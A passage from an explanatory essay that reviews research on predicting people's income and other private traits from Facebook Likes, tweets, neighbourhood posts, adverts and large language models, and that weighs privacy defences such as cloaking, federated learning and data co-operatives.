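Cloaking requires a cutoff, but income is a continuous quantity without a natural one. If an advertiser targets the "top fifth of earners", a user near the line might stay out of that group by hiding a few Likes. Hiding income from a model that estimates it in dollars would be harder, because each hidden Like changes the estimate only a little and the user doesn't know when to stop.

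The larger problem with hiding Likes is that they added little to the accuracy of predictions based on status updates. If everyone had hidden every Like, the income predictions would have been almost as good. Goethals and colleagues did not test hiding text, and it is not clear what a user would hide, since slang, self-reference and mood appear throughout a person's writing.

Adding harmless material to a profile does not look promising either. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) tested this on organisations, using 188 facts planted in public material that its analysis program could recover. Adding neutral, true sentences hid none of them. In earlier work on personal profiles, the same researchers found that adding contradictory material did not overturn a well-supported inference, but displacing the items behind it did. Displacing items is practical when a fact rests on a few of them, but the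 evidence for a person's income is spread over thousands of words.

Users can unlike a Page themselves, but group cloaking needs the platform to run the software and respect the result. Goethals and colleagues argue that platforms might agree to this to keep users who would otherwise withdraw all their data, and to avoid stricter laws. This seems optimistic for a company that earns its money from targeted advertising, and Chen and colleagues had already shown that a company could work around cloaking.

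### What Matz proposes

In 2019, Matz and colleagues asked for ethical guidelines and regulation, and wanted people to know how much their data can reveal. They also wanted users to control who uses their data and why, so that people could decide for themselves whether better services are worth the risk of abuse.

Matz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that in most of the world, including the US, a company could legally predict people's income from their Facebook profiles without their knowledge. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was stricter about profiling, with requirements such as transparency and consent, but did not ban it entirely. The researchers doubted that consent would always be freely given, since job applicants might feel pressure to agree even if they found the analysis invasive.

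Matz has since become much more doubtful about leaving the decision to users. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a 2022 *Wired* article titled "Now isn't the time to give users control over their data". In the Hidden Brain episode, she called such control a burden that people are not really equipped to take on.

Cox (2025) interviewed Matz for Columbia University's magazine in *What Your Digital Footprint Says About You*. Matz named income, along with religion, politics, health and sexuality, as information that could be used against people. She said that reading every app's terms would be a full-time job, and called it "an illusion" that users can manage this by themselves. She admitted that she clicks "accept all" herself when her baby is crying and she needs to find something quickly.

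This is mainly a change of emphasis, because the 2019 paper had also asked for regulation. It is also reasonably consistent with the cloaking study. Cloaking still gives users a choice, but the software identifies which of a hundred Likes matter.

Matz's main proposal now is that companies should have to ask before they collect personal data, instead of leaving people to opt out. She argues for this in *The Case for Privacy by Design* (Matz, 2025), an extract adapted from her book *Mindmasters*. An app would start in a generic version, and users would share their data only if the personalised version was noticeably better. This would help people hide their income, provided that they never opted in anywhere. Companies could still use volunteers' data to build a model that predicts income.

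She also recommends federated learning, and suggests governments could require it of companies that are very large or handle sensitive data. The company sends its model to the user's phone, the model learns from the data there, and the phone sends back an encrypted update. The raw data never leave the phone. Matz's example is Netflix, which could recommend films this way without collecting anybody's viewing history.

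Federated learning keeps users' data on their phones, but a model on the phone could still estimate that its owner is poor and be used to show them a payday loan advert, without the lender seeing any of their posts. Preventing that would take a rule about what companies may predict or how they may use predictions, as well as a rule about where they keep the data.

In *An Excerpt from Mindmasters*, Matz proposes data co-operatives, modelled on the winemakers' co-operative in her home village. Members would pool their data, hire experts to manage it, and bargain with companies as a group. The co-operative would have a legal duty to act in its members' interests. Her examples are mostly medical, where members learn something useful from the pooled data, as when pregnant women share health data to learn about risks. Members already know their own income, so it is less obvious what they would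 gain from a better prediction of it. For income data, the main benefit would be the power to bargain with companies, including the power to refuse them.

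## Income and other private attributes inferred from other data and by language models

Other researchers have estimated income from tweets, neighbourhood forums and the adverts people see. Some of their figures look much better than the 0.43 that Matz and colleagues reported, but the best ones come from predicting something easier than one person's income.

### Twitter users and the pay of their occupations

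Four years before the Facebook study, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.633 for predicting income from Twitter data. They searched Twitter for accounts matching the job titles in a UK government list of occupations and removed about half of the results by hand, including a "spare time guitarist". This left 5,191 users in 55 occupational groups, with 10.8 million tweets. As each user's income, they used the mean UK pay for that user's occupational group in 2013, which was £10,793 for hairdressers and £50,952 for production managers.

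The best predictors were 200 clusters of related words, which reached a correlation of 0.608 on their own. The Twitter study's advantage over the Facebook study may come partly from the type of model. On the Twitter data, a linear model, the kind Matz and colleagues used, reached only 0.506, while a model that allowed for curved relations reached 0.633.

The choice of target probably matters more. The model only has to identify an occupation to predict that group's average pay, and it could learn from an average of about 75 other members of the same group. One of the ten most useful word clusters was about hair ("comb", "curlers", "dye"), which presumably helped the model identify hairdressers.

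Suppose that tweets reveal a person's occupation but nothing about pay within that occupation. The correlation with the person's actual income would then be

0.633 × √(share of income variance that lies between occupations).

If occupation accounts for half of the variance in income, the Twitter model's estimated correlation with personal income is 0.45. If it accounts for a third, the estimate is 0.37. The Twitter model would match the Facebook model's 0.43 if occupation accounted for about 46% of the variance. Tweets probably also contain some information about pay differences within occupations, which would raise these estimates.

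Finding accounts through job titles also makes the task easier, because people who state their job on Twitter probably tweet about work more than others do. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) describes a similar problem in research on political orientation. Classifiers were 91% accurate for political figures but 68% accurate for users with a modest interest in politics. A classifier trained on the political figures was 11% accurate when tested on the modestly interested users.

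Another weakness of the income figures is that Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues assigned UK pay levels to all users without knowing where they lived. The most informative word cluster was about US politics ("gop", "congressional"), so many of the users were probably American.

As on Facebook, people with lower incomes used more informal spellings. But high earners on Twitter wrote more than other users about politics, charities and business, rather than holidays and shopping. Their tweets were also more neutral, with the share of positive tweets 5 percentage points lower and the share of negative tweets 4 points lower. They expressed more anger, as mentioned earlier, but only by about a quarter of a percentage point.

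These differences may reflect how people use the two sites. People who give a job title on Twitter are often writing for colleagues and clients, while Facebook posts mostly go to friends. The Twitter comparison also did not adjust for age and gender, although the low-income group appeared to contain many more women and young people.

### The 2019 model on six million Twitter users

Matz and Schwartz later helped apply the Facebook model to Twitter. In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (2021), they joined Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues in trying to predict the health of US counties from tweets. Twitter users are not typical of their counties. Pollsters usually correct for this kind of problem by reweighting, so that if a sample has too few rich people, each one counts for more. To reweight by income, the researchers needed the users' incomes,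 which they estimated for 6.06 million people with the status-update version of the model (r = 0.41).

The estimates looked too low. The average estimated county median was $36,437, compared with $48,280 in the census. Survey figures from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, implied about $58,660 for Twitter users. The model therefore made Twitter users look poorer than the general population, when they were probably richer.

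Some of this gap may come from comparing different kinds of income. The study's census brackets match those the Census Bureau uses for household income, while the Facebook model predicts personal income.

Another cause is shrinkage, which means that a model's predictions stay close to the average of its training data. A model with little information about somebody does best by guessing near that average, and the ridge penalty also pulls predictions toward it. If predictions are well calibrated, their spread is r times the spread of the real values. In the earlier illustration, two thirds of real incomes lie between $16,000 and $100,000. With r = 0.41, two thirds of the predictions would lie between about $27,500 and $58,000.

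These predictions shrank towards the average of a survey panel that skewed towards low incomes, which lowered their average as well as narrowing their range. Shrinkage by itself only narrows the range. The move from Facebook to Twitter may have lowered the predictions further, if people use more slang in tweets.

Reweighting by these estimates made the health predictions worse. Their average correlation with the real figures for heart disease deaths, suicides, life satisfaction and self-rated health fell from 0.640 to 0.599. Much of this drop is due to shrinkage, the tendency of predicted incomes to cluster near the average, which leaves too few users in the highest and lowest brackets. If 5% of a county's residents have high incomes but the model puts only one of the county's 100 Twitter users in that bracket, that person's tweets count five times and can distort the county's result.

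Giorgi and colleagues fixed this in two steps. They stretched the estimates until the national share of users in each income bracket matched Pew's figures, which raised the correlation to 0.625. Then they merged brackets with fewer than 50 users in a county, which raised it to 0.674. They chose that minimum by comparing results on the same four health measures, so the gain might be somewhat smaller elsewhere. Still, the estimates evidently carry some information about groups, even though their dollar values are unreliable. The researchers could not check the estimates for individuals because they did not know the users' real incomes.

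In *Well-Being Depends on Social Comparison*, Giorgi, Guntuku and colleagues (2021) applied the same income model to 5.9 million Twitter users and found that people in richer counties were slightly less happy than people with the same estimated income elsewhere. They estimated happiness from the users' tweets too, with a model whose predictions correlated at only 0.21 with people's own reports.

Using the same tweets for both estimates is a serious problem. If the two models' errors were unrelated, estimated income and estimated happiness could correlate at no more than 0.41 × 0.21, or about 0.09, even if real income and real happiness were perfectly correlated. The study found a standardised coefficient of 0.59. Most of this must come from something the two models share, perhaps cheerful phrases that raise both estimates.

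The coefficient for richer neighbours was only -0.013 to -0.026, small enough that this overlap could have produced it. Giorgi, Guntuku and colleagues acknowledge that the shared source could affect their results. Earlier surveys of self-reported happiness found the same pattern and are better evidence for it.

### Personality and whole neighbourhoods

Income has received little attention compared with other attributes. Of the 327 studies that Hinds and Joinson reviewed, 241 predicted gender, often with accuracy above 80%, and 157 predicted age. Only 13 predicted income, and none of those used Facebook data.

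Meta-analyses put the correlation between predicted and measured personality at roughly 0.3 to 0.4, a little below the 0.43 for income. In *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining*, Marengo and Montag (2020) calculated the average of 0.34 mentioned earlier from 23 studies. Seventeen of these used data from myPersonality, so the average depends heavily on the users of one app.

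A much higher figure comes from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours that checks new users' addresses by post. In *Lady and the Tramp Nextdoor*, Iqbal, Ghafouri and colleagues (2023) collected 2.6 million posts from about 67,600 US and UK neighbourhoods and explained 84% of the variance in median neighbourhood income (R² = 0.841). The analysis did not use any individual's income.

A neighbourhood's average income is easier to predict than one person's income because individual quirks cancel out. Suppose that each resident's posts explain 16% of the variance in personal income and that differences between neighbourhoods account for 4%. Averaging the posts of 1,000 residents per neighbourhood would then explain about 87% of the variance in neighbourhood income. But knowing every neighbourhood's income exactly would still explain only 4% of the variance in personal income. The 4% is realistic,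 since zip code income correlated with personal income at 0.21 in the Facebook study, and squaring that gives about 4%.

The model that reached 84% also used data other than text, namely official crime statistics, the number of registered users and a measure of inequality in the surrounding area. Iqbal and colleagues calculated the inequality measure from the incomes of nearby neighbourhoods, including the one whose income they were trying to predict, so the model's inputs already contained some information about that income. Text alone explained 35% of the variance in the US and 59% in the UK in neighbourhoods not used for training. Consistent with the Facebook results, posts from richer neighbourhoods were more positive.

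### Large language models

All these methods need training data with known incomes, or at least a substitute such as occupational pay. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT, can infer income from a new person's writing without such data, because it has already learned from an enormous amount of text which jobs, habits and expressions tend to go with higher incomes.

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave LLMs real Reddit profiles and asked them to infer attributes such as location, income and sex. The models' first answer was right up to 85% of the time, and the right answer was among their top three up to 95% of the time. People doing the same work cost 100 times as much and took 240 times as long.

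The 85% figure covers all the attributes together, and sex is much easier to guess than income. People labelled the correct answers by reading the profiles, so a "correct" income is one that a careful reader would also have guessed, which may differ from what the person earned.

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge Facebook users' personalities from their status updates, without any training for the task. The judgements correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average, slightly below the 0.34 average in the meta-analysis of the older method, which requires training a model.

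#### Guessing income from adverts

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, compared LLM predictions of income with self-reported incomes. (This is a different Chen from the one who proposed cloaking.) They used 435,000 adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers between 2021 and 2023. The LLM had no access to the volunteers' own posts or Likes. Since Facebook chooses adverts partly based on what it has learned about a user, the adverts might reveal some of that information.

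The table shows how often the LLM was right when it used a volunteer's whole advert history. For comparison, it also shows how often one would be right by always giving the most common answer in Australia or the most common among the volunteers. The figures for the volunteers are calculated from the published make-up of the sample.

| Attribute (number of options) | Commonest answer in Australia | Commonest answer among volunteers | LLM |
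|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 36% | 64% | 75% |
| Age (7) | 21% | 21% | 41% |
| Employment (3) | 57% | 57% | 62% |
| Education (3) | 22% | 42% | 45% |
| Party preference (5) | 3% | 37% | 40% |
| Income (12) | 9% | 16% | 9% |

Chen, Tag and colleagues compare the LLM with national figures, which makes some of its results look better than they are because the volunteers were not typical Australians. Only 3% of them supported the Liberal-National coalition, the most common choice nationally. If the baseline is instead to guess the most common answer among the volunteers, the LLM did clearly better on gender and age, slightly better on employment, education and party, and worse on income.

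This slightly understates the LLM's performance, because an outsider would not know the make-up of the sample. It also counts a near miss as a complete failure. The LLM's income guess was off by an average of 2.73 brackets, compared with 3.07 for the national fixed guess. That is a reduction of 11%, similar to the reduction of about 10% calculated earlier for the 2019 Facebook model, but the two measures differ, so the comparison is rough.

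The LLM could infer almost nothing about income from short browsing sessions with about seven adverts each. It chose the right income bracket 10% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, and was off by 3.17 brackets on average. Six people who looked at 100 of the sessions did no better.

Newer models were not clearly better at inferring income either. On the same 100 sessions, accuracy for gender rose from 60% with GPT-4o to 76% with GPT-5, but the average error for income also rose, from 2.66 brackets to 2.81. A hundred sessions are too few to rank the models, but the adverts may contain little information about income.

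#### Cheaper, but not clearly more accurate

The biggest change since 2019 is that predicting income requires far less. Matz and colleagues needed a paid survey, a large archive of donated profiles and people who could build a statistical model. With an LLM, somebody with basic technical skills can get an estimate without knowing anyone's income in advance. In the advert study, the LLM cost 223 times less than human readers and worked 52 times faster.

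There is no good evidence that estimates of individual income have become more accurate. The obvious test is to give an LLM the status updates of people whose incomes are known, but none of these studies did that. Staab and colleagues relied on readers' labels, Peters and Matz studied personality rather than income, and Chen, Tag and colleagues used adverts rather than status updates. LLMs have improved a great deal since these experiments, so a new test might well give a better result.

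The largest gains may come from finding more information about a person. *Profiling for Pennies*, a 2026 paper, deals with the privacy risks of LLM agents, which can search for information and carry out a series of steps by themselves. It cites the "mosaic effect", in which facts that are harmless separately become revealing when combined.

The accurate wage models of Vafa and colleagues relied on facts such as occupation and work experience, which many people also publish on a professional profile. An AI agent that found these facts could probably estimate income better than one that studied a person's slang, although it might also confuse two people with the same name or rely on a job the person no longer holds.

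#### Can people spot and block the clues?

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 US adults to judge which of eight attributes an LLM could infer from short comments. Random answers would have been right 40% of the time. Participants were right more than 60% of the time for location and relationship status, but only 42–50% of the time for a group of attributes that included income.

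The researchers then told the participants which attribute the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment. Only 28% of their rewrites stopped the LLM from inferring the attribute. ChatGPT's rewrites did so in 50% of cases, and a tool designed to remove personal details did so in at most 24%.

Many participants changed the wording but left the clue in place. In a comment about how an MBA had opened doors, one participant hid the writer's exact qualification by replacing "MBA" with "my degree". Another removed "career-wise" but kept "MBA", which did not help. Making the text vaguer or more general worked more often than paraphrasing it.

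The comments were synthetic, and Wang and colleagues chose ones from which an LLM could infer an attribute, so the survey does not show how often real posts reveal income. The task was also easier in one respect than protecting a real profile, because participants knew what they were trying to hide and had only one short comment to fix, while a real profile may hold years of posts.
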